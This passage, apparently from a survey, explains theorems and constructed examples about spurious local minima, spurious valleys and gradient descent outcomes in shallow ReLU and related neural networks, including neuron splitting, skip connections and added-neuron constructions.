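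which no finite pair of neurons computes exactly. The exponential example shows how this can happen. Two neurons fit the labels $0,\tfrac32,\tfrac{15}8$ exactly whenever $e^{w_1}$ and $e^{w_2}$ are different and add up to $\tfrac54$. As both approach $\tfrac58$, the output weights diverge and the function approaches $\tfrac32(1+x)(\tfrac58)^x$.

In the channels that Martinelli and colleagues observed, the loss kept falling, but so slowly that a run seems to have reached an ordinary flat minimum. Runs from a standard random initialization entered channels with substantial probability on every dataset they tried, and more often when the target function was rough. The losses in the channels were about the same as at minima with finite weights. Martinelli and colleagues conjecture that the channels lead to local minima at infinity. If so, the channels resemble the supposed minima of the XOR network.

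### Copying neurons in a ReLU network

A ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, so $H$ is zero on a finite dataset unless an example lies exactly on the copied neuron's kink. When no example does, copying a neuron always preserves a local minimum. After a small change to the two copies, their sum is still one linear function on the examples where they are active, and a small change to the original neuron could have produced the same function. The larger network therefore cannot reach a lower loss nearby.

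This holds only until a kink crosses a training example. In a large dataset, a tiny change in the weights is enough to cause that, and the loss can then fall. The population loss describes large datasets better, because every kink has some inputs near it.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied the population loss for Gaussian inputs and a teacher with $k$ orthonormal neurons. This is the setting of the certified six-neuron minimum. All output weights are 1, so they split a neuron $w_i$ into $\alpha w_i$ and $(1-\alpha)w_i$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the copies move by $u$ and $-u$, their formulas for the Hessian give a second-order change of

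$$\frac{u^\top M_iu}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)},\qquad M_i=\sum_{j\ne i}h(w_i,w_j)-\sum_{j}h(w_i,v_j),$$

$$h(w,v)=\frac{\|v\|\sin\theta}{2\pi\|w\|}\big(I-\bar w\bar w^\top+\bar n\bar n^\top\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$, $\bar w$ is the unit vector along $w$, and $\bar n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to $w$ in the plane of $w$ and $v$. If $M_i$ has a negative eigenvalue, the split point is a saddle.

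The matrix in brackets always has trace $d$, the number of inputs. The trace of $M_i$ is therefore negative, and $M_i$ has a negative eigenvalue, whenever

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\|w_j\|\sin\theta(w_i,w_j)\;<\;\sum_j\|v_j\|\sin\theta(w_i,v_j).$$

The left side measures how much the other student neurons contribute away from the direction of $w_i$, and the right side measures the same for the teacher. At the six-neuron minimum, the rounded weights give about 5.2 on the left and 5.4 on the right for the reversed neuron, and about 4.9 and 5.3 for each of the others. Splitting any of the six neurons therefore turns the minimum into a saddle.

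Safran and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the student has $n\le k$ neurons whose lengths add up to at most $k$. Then every non-global minimum has a neuron that gives a saddle when split, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The inequality above explains the two conditions. Choose the longest student neuron:

1. The left side is at most the total length of the other neurons. Since the longest neuron has at least $1/n$ of the total length, the others have at most $k(1-\tfrac1n)\le k-1$.
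2. The squared cosines between this neuron and the teacher's vectors add up to at most 1, and a sine between 0 and 1 is at least its own square. The right side is therefore at least $k-1$.
3. If the two sides are equal for every longest neuron, all student neurons have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and are parallel to teacher vectors. If they all point the same way as the teacher's vectors, the minimum is global. If any is reversed, the gradient is not zero.

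They could not prove the assumption that the lengths always add up to at most $k$, only the weaker bound of $kn$. To test the assumption, they ran gradient descent 500 times from random starts for each $n=k$ from 6 to 100, plus 100 times from very large weights. Every minimum they found satisfied it, usually with a total just below $k$. Every $M_i$ had a negative eigenvalue, so splitting any neuron of any of these minima gives a saddle.

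At a global minimum, by contrast, the other student neurons cancel the teacher's terms exactly, so $M_i=0$, and splitting a neuron gives another global minimum. When the student and the teacher have the same width, the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum. Safran and colleagues prove that adding even one neuron to the student removes this advantage, because the loss is then not even locally convex around any global minimum at which it is differentiable.

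### Which symmetric minima disappear

The theorem about splitting covers only the points that come from copying a neuron, but a wider network can also have other new minima. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, followed three of their symmetric families as the student grows, for a teacher with $k$ neurons and $k$ inputs. The table gives their results for large $k$.

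| Reversed neurons | Student with $k$ neurons | $k+1$ neurons | $k+2$ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spurious minimum | Spurious minimum | Saddle |
| $k-1$ | Spurious minimum | Spurious minimum | Saddle |
| $k$ | Spurious minimum | Saddle | No such family |

The family with one reversed neuron matters most for training, because runs from random starts reach it. With one extra neuron, its spurious minima first appear at $k=8$ instead of $k=6$. They are close to the old ones but not copies of them. For large $k$, their loss is about $0.267/k$, compared with $0.297/k$ without the extra neuron. (The paper misprints both coefficients as ten times larger.) A run that escapes from a split point can therefore still get stuck at a slightly lower loss.

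Adding a second extra neuron hardly changes the loss at this critical point but gives it negative curvature in some directions. With one extra neuron, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue in this family is only about 0.004, so the minimum is already close to becoming a saddle. With two, Arjevani and Field consider only the diagonal block of the Hessian for the last two neurons, which has an eigenvalue of about −0.12. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most that of any diagonal block, so the full Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue. By symmetry, there are at least $k-2$ independent descent directions.

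When all neurons are reversed, one extra neuron is enough, but the escape is slow. The negative eigenvalue approaches

$$\frac14-\frac{1+\sqrt5}{4\pi}\approx-0.0075 .$$

The results also hold for teachers close enough to the orthonormal one, because none of the eigenvalues involved is zero. They do not cover every family of minima. Arjevani and Field note that minima with more than one reversed neuron may remain minima when two neurons are added, although searches with up to 20 teacher neurons found no such minima.

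### A minimum that survives at every width

For some teachers, extra neurons never remove all the spurious minima. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give an example with two Gaussian inputs and no biases in either network. The teacher has three neurons, whose vectors have length 1 and point at angles 0°, 150° and 240°. They prove that for every student with at least three neurons, the population loss has a spurious local minimum with positive output weights.

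They start with a student of three neurons. A computer-checked certificate, similar to Safran and Shamir's, shows that a tiny box around a point they found numerically contains exactly one minimum, and that this minimum is strict. They prove without a numerical bound that its loss is positive. The teacher's output has a kink along the line $x_1=0$, caused by its neuron at angle 0, and no student in the box has a kink there, so none can match the teacher.

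The minimum fits the teacher well. Its loss is about 0.0042, which leaves about 1.7% of the variance of the teacher's output unexplained.

In two dimensions only one direction is perpendicular to a neuron, so $M_i$ is a single number. Splitting the neuron therefore gives a saddle if the student's sum is smaller than the teacher's, and the split point remains a local minimum if it is larger. In the table, a neuron's size is its output weight times the length of its hidden weights.

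| Neuron | Angle | Size | Sum over other student neurons | Sum over teacher neurons | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 319.9° | 1.000 | 1.65 | 1.80 | Saddle |
| 2 | 190.1° | 1.391 | 1.27 | 1.58 | Saddle |
| 3 | 65.4° | 0.604 | 2.11 | 2.00 | Local minimum |

The sizes add up to slightly less than 3, as in the experiments with orthonormal teachers. Two of the three neurons give saddles when split, but the third does not. A student with $n$ neurons can therefore keep the first two and divide the third into $n-2$ equal copies without creating a saddle.

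The second-order test alone does not quite prove that this is a minimum, because the loss is flat when output weight moves between the copies. Zimmermann and colleagues close the gap with a merging argument:

1. Let $R(\gamma)$ be proportional to the rate at which the loss changes when a new neuron at angle $\gamma$ gets a small positive output weight. At the minimum, $R$ is convex near 65.4°, and it stays convex there after a small change of the weights.
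2. Take any wide network near the split point, and merge the copies into one neuron that has their total size and their size-weighted average angle.
3. The merged network has three neurons and lies close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least as high as the loss there.
4. The loss of the wide network exceeds the loss of the merged one by a squared term, which is never negative, plus a positive multiple of the difference between the weighted average of $R$ over the copies and $R$ at their average angle. By Jensen's inequality, this difference is not negative either, because $R$ is convex.

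So no nearby wide network has a lower loss. Zimmermann and colleagues place this lemma in a line of work on duplicated neurons that includes a 2025 paper by Wu, Şimşek and Ged on ReLU-like networks.

For more than three neurons the minimum is flat, and a path of the same kind leads out of it. A copy with zero output weight can turn until it points close to 320° and then gain a small positive output weight. This lowers the loss because $R$ is negative near 320°. Splitting a neuron there gives a saddle. Gradient descent stays on the plateau, but a wide student with even one small spare neuron near 320° is not at a minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues do not measure how often training ends at these points.

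Their minima rely on neurons that share a direction, which is unavoidable for very wide students. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that in two dimensions, a critical point with positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. With this three-neuron teacher, a student with a thousand neurons uses at most six directions at such a point. For every odd teacher width from three upward, some teacher reaches the bound.

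### A linear skip connection

A small change to the network removes these minima. Zimmermann and colleagues add a trainable linear term, called a skip connection because it passes the input directly to the output:

$$F(x)=b\cdot x+\sum_i s_i\max(0,w_i\cdot x),$$

where each $w_i$ has length 1. The teacher may have a linear term too. Since $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$, every ReLU network is a network of absolute values plus a linear function. If the teacher has output weights $t_k$ and unit vectors $v_k$, the loss without a skip connection is

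$$L_{\text{ReLU}}=L_{\text{abs}}+\tfrac18\Big\|\sum_is_iw_i-\sum_kt_kv_k\Big\|^2,$$

where $L_{\text{abs}}$ is the loss of the two networks with $\tfrac12|z|$ in place of the ReLU. A trained skip connection can make the second term zero whatever the neurons do. At the spurious minimum of the three-neuron teacher, that term is only about 0.0001 of the total loss of 0.0042. But its slope is not zero, and it balances the slope of $L_{\text{abs}}$. Once the skip connection has removed it, the neurons are no longer at a critical point.

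Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with the skip connection, every local minimum fits the teacher exactly under these conditions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, the loss is the population loss, and the networks have one hidden layer and no biases.
- The teacher's output weights are positive, and its vectors lie in a plane. The number of inputs can be larger than two.
- The student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.
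- The student's output weights are positive or zero at the minimum. Nearby settings with negative output weights still count when deciding whether a point is a minimum.

The proof assumes that a spurious minimum exists and derives a contradiction. If some student neuron has output weight zero, the fit must be exact. Otherwise, all the student's vectors lie in the teacher's plane. Since $|w\cdot x|$ depends only on the line through $w$, not on which way $w$ points, the proof compares student lines with teacher lines. At a spurious minimum, the curvature that determines the effect of copying a neuron is negative at every student neuron. Two student neurons on the same line would therefore create a descent direction, so all the student lines must be different. A teacher line must also lie between any two neighboring student lines, which is impossible if the student has more neurons than the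 teacher. If the widths are equal, the student and teacher lines alternate around the circle, and Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction in which the loss curves downward.

AI systems did much of the work of finding these proofs. Between July and September 2026, the researchers used coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and write proofs. At first, other AI agents judged informal arguments, but they missed errors, so the researchers switched to Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Every theorem now has a Lean proof. The last step of the argument for equal widths depends on a trigonometric inequality whose proof the AI search found. The researchers tried repeatedly to make that proof readable but failed, so the full derivation exists only in Lean.

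Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds even when the teacher's vectors do not lie in a plane. Several parts of the proof work in any dimension, including the one that places the student's vectors in the span of the teacher's. The comparison of lines fails in three or more dimensions because it uses the lines' order around a circle, which exists only in a plane. The effect of a skip connection in deeper networks is also an open question.

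A weaker result holds for a finite dataset labeled by the teacher. If the inputs resemble a Gaussian sample closely enough, any minimum that has the lowest loss within a fixed distance of itself has zero training loss. How close the resemblance must be depends on that distance. It is unknown whether the skip connection also rules out spurious minima that are lowest only within a much smaller distance.

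## Theorems that rule out spurious minima or valleys

A skip connection removes spurious minima by changing the network. Other theorems restrict the activation, the width or the data instead, and most of their proofs use the same observation. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its hidden weights can change without changing the loss. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the slope in that output weight is

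$$\sum_i r_i\,g(x_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the error on example $i$ and $g(x_i)$ is the neuron's activation there. If a small change of the hidden weights makes this sum nonzero, a small output weight of the right sign lowers the loss, so the point is not a local minimum. The theorems differ mainly in which functions $g$ a small change can reach.

### Linear networks

A linear network has $\sigma(z)=z$ and computes $R\cdot x$, where $R=\sum_j v_jw_j$. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that some shallow linear networks have no spurious minima under squared error, and Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that deep ones have only global minima and saddles. Yun and colleagues extended this to any differentiable loss that is a function of the product of the weights and, as a function of that product, has no critical points except global minima. Their result requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as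 the input or the output layer, so any width is enough when there is one output.

The proof is short for one hidden layer and one output. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $R$, and suppose that $G\neq0$ at a critical point. The gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $v_jG$, so every $v_j$ is zero. Since $v_1=0$, we can change $w_1$ slightly to make $w_1\cdot G\neq0$ without changing the loss. The derivative with respect to $v_1$ is $w_1\cdot G$, so moving $v_1$ slightly one way now lowers the loss and moving it the other way raises it. The critical point is therefore a saddle. If instead $G=0$, then $R$ is a critical point of the loss as a function of $R$, and hence a global minimum.

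A slight bend in the activation breaks this argument. Every neuron in a linear network computes a linear function, so if no neuron near the current weights can lower the loss, no neuron anywhere can. Now let the activation be $z+\varepsilon\max(0,z)$. The sum over the examples of the least-squares error times the neuron's output is still zero for every neuron that is active on all examples, but not for a neuron whose kink lies among the data. On the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, where the errors are $-\tfrac16,\tfrac13,-\tfrac16$, a neuron that switches on at $x=1$ gives the sum $-\varepsilon/6$, which is nonzero for every positive $\varepsilon$. But that neuron is far from the current weights. Yun and colleagues therefore describe the property that local minima are global as brittle.

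### At least as many neurons as examples

A wide nonlinear network can also have critical points that are guaranteed to be global minima. Karhadkar and colleagues trace this line of work back to papers by Poston and colleagues in 1991 and by Gori and Tesi in 1992. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of hidden outputs, with one row per example and one column per neuron. At a critical point the slopes in the output weights vanish:

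$$\Phi^\top r=0 .$$

If the rows of $\Phi$ are linearly independent, the only solution is $r=0$, so the network fits the data exactly. Independent rows also mean that the columns span every possible list of labels, so solving a linear system gives output weights that fit the labels exactly.

With $m$ examples, $\Phi$ needs at least $m$ columns for its rows to be independent. The network's constant supplies one column, so $m-1$ neurons can be enough. But width doesn't guarantee independence. When every neuron is active on all three examples above, each column is a straight line in $x$, and the rank is 2 however many neurons the network has. In the sigmoid minima that Ding and colleagues constructed for any width, all neurons are identical, so their columns are too.

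Nguyen and Hein (2017) gave conditions on the data instead. Yun and colleagues work out what their theorem implies for a shallow network. Suppose that the inputs, each with an extra coordinate equal to 1, are linearly independent, and that the activation's slope is never zero. Then every critical point with some nonzero output weight $v_j$ is a global minimum. To see why, set the gradient in neuron $j$'s weights and bias to zero:

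$$v_j\sum_i r_i\,\sigma'(z_{ij})\,(x_i,1)=0 .$$

Because the inputs are independent, every coefficient $r_i\sigma'(z_{ij})$ is zero, and therefore every error is zero. But with $d$ input coordinates, at most $d+1$ examples can have independent inputs, and a linear function plus a constant then fits any labels. Yun and colleagues see little merit in using a nonlinear network for such data. Their own theorem about the least-squares fit covers exactly the data that this theorem excludes.

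### Spurious valleys

A weaker result for wide networks rules out spurious valleys. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines a spurious valley as a connected component of the set of all weights with loss at most some level $c$ that contains no global minimum. If there are none, a continuous path leads from any weights to a global minimum without the loss ever rising.

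They proved that a shallow network with at least as many neurons as examples has no spurious valleys. The activation can be any continuous function and the loss any convex function of the outputs. For squared error, a path can be built as follows:

1. If the hidden outputs do not span everything the network could produce on the data, some columns of $\Phi$ are linearly dependent. The output weights can then change together without changing any output. Continue until one neuron involved in the dependence has output weight zero.
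2. Move that neuron's hidden weights, which leaves the loss unchanged, until its outputs are independent of those of the other neurons.
3. Repeat until the columns span every reachable output.
4. Move the output weights in a straight line to their best values. The loss is convex in them, so it never rises.

The first three stages keep the loss exactly constant. Yu and Chen's argument used a small change that could raise it.

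For polynomial activations, the width sufficient to rule out spurious valleys does not depend on the number of training examples. With $\sigma(z)=z^2$, $d$ inputs, one output and squared error, $2d+1$ neurons are enough for every data distribution. For ten inputs, that is 21 neurons, while with nine or fewer, some distribution produces arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. Linear networks of any depth and widths have no spurious valleys under squared error.

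No such universal width exists for the ReLU or the sigmoid. Venturi and colleagues proved that for every width, some distribution of inputs and labels gives a loss with a spurious valley, which can be arbitrarily far above the global minimum and have arbitrarily high walls. Their positive theorem implies that any such distribution contains more distinct inputs than the network has neurons. These are worst cases, and the guarantee is better for random initialization. If the activation is a ReLU and the hidden weights and biases start as random points on a sphere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a path of non-increasing loss leads to within $\lambda$ of the lowest loss any function of the input could reach. The path only needs to change the output weights, and the required width is of order $\tfrac1\lambda\log\tfrac1{\lambda\delta}$.

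### The way out of the least-squares minimum

On the three-point dataset, the network has a spurious minimum but no spurious valley. At the minimum, the first neuron reproduces the least-squares line and the second is unused, with $w_2=0$, $b_2=1$ and $v_2=0$. Two neurons and the constant give three columns for three examples, which is just enough.

Move the second neuron along $w_2=t$, $b_2=1-2t$ while $v_2$ stays at zero. At $t=1$ it has become $\max(0,x-1)$. The loss is $\tfrac1{12}$ throughout, but the slope in $v_2$ changes:

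| $t$ | Second neuron at $x=0,1,2$ | Slope in $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0, 1/4, 1 | −1/12 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1/6 |

Up to $t=\tfrac12$ the neuron is linear on the data, and using it doesn't lower the loss. Beyond that its kink lies between the first two examples, and raising $v_2$ lowers the loss. From $t=1$, the output weights can move in a straight line from $v_1=1$, $v_2=0$, $c=-1$ to $v_1=0$, $v_2=1$, $c=0$. A fraction $s$ of the way along, every error is $1-s$ times its starting value, and the loss is $(1-s)^2/12$, which falls to zero at $s=1$.

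Gradient descent does not take this path because the gradient is zero along the first stretch. The slopes in $w_2$ and $b_2$ are proportional to $v_2$, which is zero, and the slope in $v_2$ is zero until the kink reaches the data. Starting slightly off the minimum does not help, because the loss curves upward in every direction that changes the line. Gradient flow therefore settles on a nearby point of the same plateau, usually far from its edge. Venturi and colleagues state that their theorems do not determine how gradient descent performs when there are no spurious valleys.

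### Most activation patterns of a ReLU network

The output-layer argument uses only the $k$ output weights, but Karhadkar and colleagues also use the roughly $kd$ hidden weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $m$ outputs with respect to all parameters, with one row per example, and let $r$ be the vector of residuals. At a critical point $J^\top r=0$, so if $J$ has rank $m$ the fit is exact. Because $J$ has one column per parameter, it can have rank $m$ even when there are far fewer neurons than examples.

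For a ReLU network, the rank of $J$ depends mostly on the activation pattern, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each neuron and a column for each example. Karhadkar and colleagues use results on random tables of this kind to study the critical points. They show that if $k\ge m/d$ and $k$ is at least a constant times $\log\tfrac{m}{\varepsilon d}$, then for almost all datasets, in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the patterns, every differentiable critical point with nonzero output weights is a global minimum. With 10 inputs and 500 examples, the first condition requires 50 neurons instead of 500.

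This count includes patterns that no weights can produce. In the same example, a single neuron without a bias can produce about $10^{19}$ of the $3\times10^{150}$ conceivable rows, so every pattern that occurs could belong to the exceptional fraction. The count is fully informative only when the input dimension is at least the number of examples, in which case a linear function fits the labels.

The strongest result concerns one input and neurons with biases. Each neuron is then active on the examples to one side of its kink, which leaves only $2m$ possible rows, and Karhadkar and colleagues count only patterns made of these rows. If $k\ge2m\ln(m/\varepsilon)$, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these patterns have no bad local minimum, even on the boundaries between patterns. If there are $2m\ln(2m/\varepsilon)$ neurons with positive output weights and as many with negative ones, nearly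 all patterns also contain global minima. The proof resembles the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. With enough neurons, every gap between examples very probably contains a kink.

On the three-point dataset, the theorem needs 35 neurons to guarantee that 99% of patterns are good. An exact count is possible for so small a case. Leaving out the output constant, $J$ lacks full rank in

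$$\frac{3^{k+1}-2^k-1}{6^k}$$

of the patterns, so nine neurons are enough. The least-squares minimum lies among the exceptions. It needs every neuron to be either dead or active on all three examples, which describes one pattern in 59,049 for ten neurons.

Such counts can mislead because the patterns do not fill equal volumes. Ten neurons with standard normal weights have a 1.3% chance of starting in one of these states, almost 800 times the chance estimated from the count. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore also bound the volume. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and are at least $\phi$ apart, and $k\ge\tfrac4\phi\ln(m/\varepsilon)$, then the good patterns fill at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the cube in which all hidden weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. The bound requires more neurons when the inputs are closer together.

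They also measured the rank of $J$ at random weights on Gaussian data, with 100 trials for each combination of sizes. The width needed for full rank grew in proportion to the number of examples, and more slowly when there were more inputs. However, starting in a pattern without bad minima does not guarantee that training avoids them, since the weights can move into a pattern that has them.

### Networks with a penalty on the weights

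Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, analyze shallow ReLU networks without biases whose loss includes the penalty

$$\frac\beta2\sum_j\big(\|w_j\|^2+v_j^2\big).$$

Rescaling a neuron now changes the loss, so the curves of equivalent minima disappear. At any minimum, each neuron has $\|w_j\|=|v_j|$.

Their method replaces the training problem with a convex one. It assigns two vectors to each activation pattern, one for neurons with positive output weights and one for neurons with negative ones. Each vector must stay in the cone of weights that produce its pattern, so the model is linear in these vectors, and the penalty becomes $\beta$ times the sum of their lengths. The convex problem has the same minimum value as the original once the network's width reaches a critical value $m^*$, which is at most the number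 of examples $m$. Limiting the network's width corresponds to limiting how many of the vectors can be nonzero.

That limit shapes the set of global minima, in what Kim and colleagues call a staircase of connectivity. It has a second critical width, $M^*$:

| Width | Global minima |
|---|---|
| $m^*$ | Finitely many isolated points |
| $m^*+1$ or more | At least one connected set with more than one point |
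| $M^*$ | At least one isolated point remains |
| $M^*+1$ or more | No isolated points |
| $\min(m^*+M^*,\,m+1)$ or more | One connected set |

They also study paths of non-increasing loss that lead to any chosen global minimum. Each bad critical point is a global minimum of a smaller convex problem that contains only some of the patterns.

The penalty adds a useful test. It pulls unused neurons toward zero, and from zero every direction is arbitrarily close. Give such a neuron hidden weights $su$, with $\|u\|=1$, and output weight $s$ or $-s$, whichever is better. With half the sum of squared errors, the loss changes by

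$$s^2\Big(\beta-\Big|\sum_i r_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)\Big|\Big)$$

to leading order. At a local minimum this cannot be negative for any $u$. The resulting bound on the errors is the constraint in the dual of the convex problem, and combined with zero slopes for the other neurons, it implies that the minimum is global. A local minimum with a neuron at exactly zero is therefore never spurious. On the three-point dataset, an unused neuron at zero could take the direction of $\max(0,x-1)$ straight away, without first crossing a plateau.

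However, a neuron need not reach zero. Several active neurons can share one role, in which case the test does not apply. This is consistent with Christof's result that spurious minima can remain under such a penalty.

### One extra neuron

A more surprising theorem seems to remove all bad minima from any network. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, add an exponential neuron that connects the input directly to the output, and penalize its output weight:

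$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+a\,e^{w\cdot x+b},\qquad \tilde L=\text{loss of }\tilde f+\tfrac\lambda2a^2 .$$

*Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* (Liang et al., 2018) treats two-class problems with a smooth hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly with enough margin. It assumes that the original network can classify every example correctly. Then every local minimum of the modified loss $\tilde L$, which includes the extra neuron, is global. At each such minimum, the extra neuron contributes zero to the output, and the remaining weights are a global minimum of the original loss. *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) extends the theorem to squared error and other common losses, and to data that the network cannot fit.

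For squared error and distinct inputs, the proof takes two steps. At a critical point, the slopes in $a$ and $b$ are

$$\sum_i r_i\,e^{w\cdot x_i+b}+\lambda a=0,\qquad a\sum_i r_i\,e^{w\cdot x_i+b}=0,$$

and together they force $a=0$. At a local minimum, $w$ can now move slightly without changing the loss, so the first sum must be zero for every nearby $w$. Exponentials with different exponents are linearly independent over any small range of $w$, so every error is zero. Small changes to a ReLU neuron reach only a few functions on the data. Small changes to an exponential neuron reach enough of them to detect any error.

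At the least-squares minimum of the three-point dataset, the slope in $a$ is

$$-\tfrac16\,e^b\,(1-e^w)^2 ,$$

which is negative as soon as $w$ is not exactly zero. The point is no longer a minimum. But what the network gains may not be a better fit by the original neurons. The identity

$$2^x-(x+1)=0,\,0,\,1\quad\text{at }x=0,1,2$$

shows that the extra neuron can supply the curve while the original network computes $-(x+1)$. The modified network fits perfectly. On its own, the original part has a loss of 10.5, far above the $\tfrac1{12}$ it had at the supposedly bad minimum. The penalty does not discourage this, because only the product $a\,e^b$ matters to the output. Raising $b$ while lowering $a$ reduces the penalty toward zero, and no finite weights reach the end of this descent.

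Kawaguchi and Kaelbling proved that this failure is general. If the original weights are fixed at a point other than a global minimum, the modified loss has no local minimum in the added weights $a$, $b$ and $w$. An algorithm that follows the gradient must therefore either move the original weights to a global minimum or let the added weights grow without bound. They suggest monitoring the size of the added weights to detect the second case.

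Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, showed that the method does not even need a neural network. Take any loss $L(\theta)$ with lowest value zero and define

$$\tilde L(\theta,a,b)=L(\theta)\big(1+(a\,e^b-1)^2\big)+\lambda a^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives of the modified loss with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives $a=0$ and then $L(\theta)=0$, so every critical point is a global minimum. At a spurious minimum of $L$, however, choosing $a=e^{-b}$ makes the modified loss $L(\theta)+\lambda e^{-2b}$, which keeps decreasing as $b$ grows but never drops below the spurious minimum's value. Each spurious minimum of $L$ therefore becomes a minimum at infinity. Since the construction works for any loss whose lowest value is zero, the absence of spurious minima in the modified loss is not evidence of anything special about neural networks.

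Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that descending paths to infinity exist even for linear networks. The loss $(xyz-1)^2$ has no spurious minima, but along $(-\tfrac1k,\sqrt k,\tfrac1k)$ it falls toward 1 as $k$ grows, not toward its minimum of 0. Gradient flow cannot follow that particular path, because it keeps $x^2-y^2$ constant. But in general, a theorem must exclude such paths as well as spurious minima to establish where descent ends.

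One theorem covers a shallow network with at least one more neuron than there are training examples, the activation $\max(0,z)^2$, and a cubic penalty on all weights with a separate strength for each neuron. For almost all sufficiently small strengths, the loss grows without bound as the weights do, and every local minimum classifies all the training examples correctly. A local minimum may still have a higher loss than the global minimum.

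### Why the theorems and the constructions agree

None of these theorems contradicts a constructed minimum, because each pair differs in at least one assumption:

| Theorem | Constructed minimum | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks have only global minima and saddles | Least-squares fit with a nearly linear activation | The activation has a bend |
| Critical points with independent hidden features are global | Sigmoid minima for any width | All neurons are identical |
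| Networks as wide as the dataset have no spurious valleys | Five-point minimum | One neuron for five examples |
| Networks as wide as the dataset have no spurious valleys | Least-squares and sigmoid minima in wide networks | The minima are flat and have a way out |
| Networks as wide as the dataset have no spurious valleys | Six-neuron minimum of Safran and Shamir | Infinitely many inputs and fixed output weights |
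| A linear skip connection removes spurious minima | Six-neuron minimum of Safran and Shamir | No skip connection, and the teacher's vectors do not lie in a plane |

Two further theorems seem harder to reconcile with the least-squares minima because they cover leaky ReLU networks. Laurent and Brecht proved in 2018 that shallow leaky ReLU networks have no spurious minima under the hinge loss if a linear function separates the two classes. Yun and colleagues note that their construction uses a different loss and does not assume separable data. Soudry and Carmon proved in 2016 that, for almost every dataset, all differentiable local minima have zero squared error if there are at least as many hidden weights as examples. Karhadkar and colleagues point out that this theorem requires a form of dropout noise, which multiplies the neurons' outputs by random factors. When the factors differ between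 examples, neurons that are active everywhere no longer compute a linear function of the input, so the least-squares argument does not apply.

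## Theorems about where gradient descent ends up

To find out whether training stops at a spurious minimum, theorists have to follow the weights from a random start to the end of training. They can do this only in simple settings, and the outcome depends strongly on the initial biases and the size of the initial weights.

### Zero biases in one dimension

*Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) proves that the common practice of starting with zero biases and random weights can lead a shallow ReLU network to a poor local minimum, however wide the network is. The main setting has one input and $k$ neurons with hidden weights $w_j$, biases $b_j$ and output weights $v_j$, plus a constant $c$. In a widely used scheme, the $w_j$ are normal with variance 2, the $v_j$ are normal with variance $2/k$, and the $b_j$ and $c$ are zero.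 Neuron $j$ has its kink at $-b_j/w_j$, so every kink starts at $x=0$, and the network is initially a straight line on each side of zero. If the data bend elsewhere, training has to move kinks there.

Their smallest example has six points:

| $x$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired output | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A network with six neurons can reach zero loss. But as long as every kink stays between −1 and 1, the network is a straight line on each side of the data. The least-squares line on each side is $y=0$, so the loss, measured as half the mean squared error, cannot fall below 1.

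Four numbers then describe the network on the data: a slope and an intercept for each side. The right-hand slope is the sum of $v_jw_j$ over the neurons with $w_j>0$. Gradient descent changes it at a rate of order $k$, because the squares of these $w_j$ add up to about $k$. The intercepts change at a rate of order 1, because the squares of the $v_j$ add up to about 2 at any width. This difference keeps the kinks near zero:

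1. The slopes settle within a time of order $1/k$.
2. Each bias moves at a speed proportional to $|v_j|$, which is about $1/\sqrt k$, so in that time it moves by about $k^{-3/2}$.
3. The smallest $|w_j|$ among $k$ neurons is typically about $1/k$, so even the kink that moves farthest moves by only about $1/\sqrt k$.
4. A kink reaches the data only if some $|w_j|$ is below about $k^{-3/2}$, which has a probability of about $1/\sqrt k$.

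The argument works only if the least-squares line on each side passes through the origin, or very close to it. Otherwise the intercepts still have to change after the slopes have settled, and the biases have much more time to move.

Holzmüller and Steinwart considered a fixed dataset that meets this condition and has no input at zero, with a step size of at most a constant divided by $k$. They proved that for every $\gamma<\tfrac12$ there is a constant $C$ such that, with probability at least $1-Ck^{-\gamma}$, the network stays a straight line on each side of the data at every step of training. Training thus performs a separate linear regression on each side, and wider networks are more likely to fail. Any one-dimensional dataset without an input at zero can be made to meet the condition by adding three suitable points.

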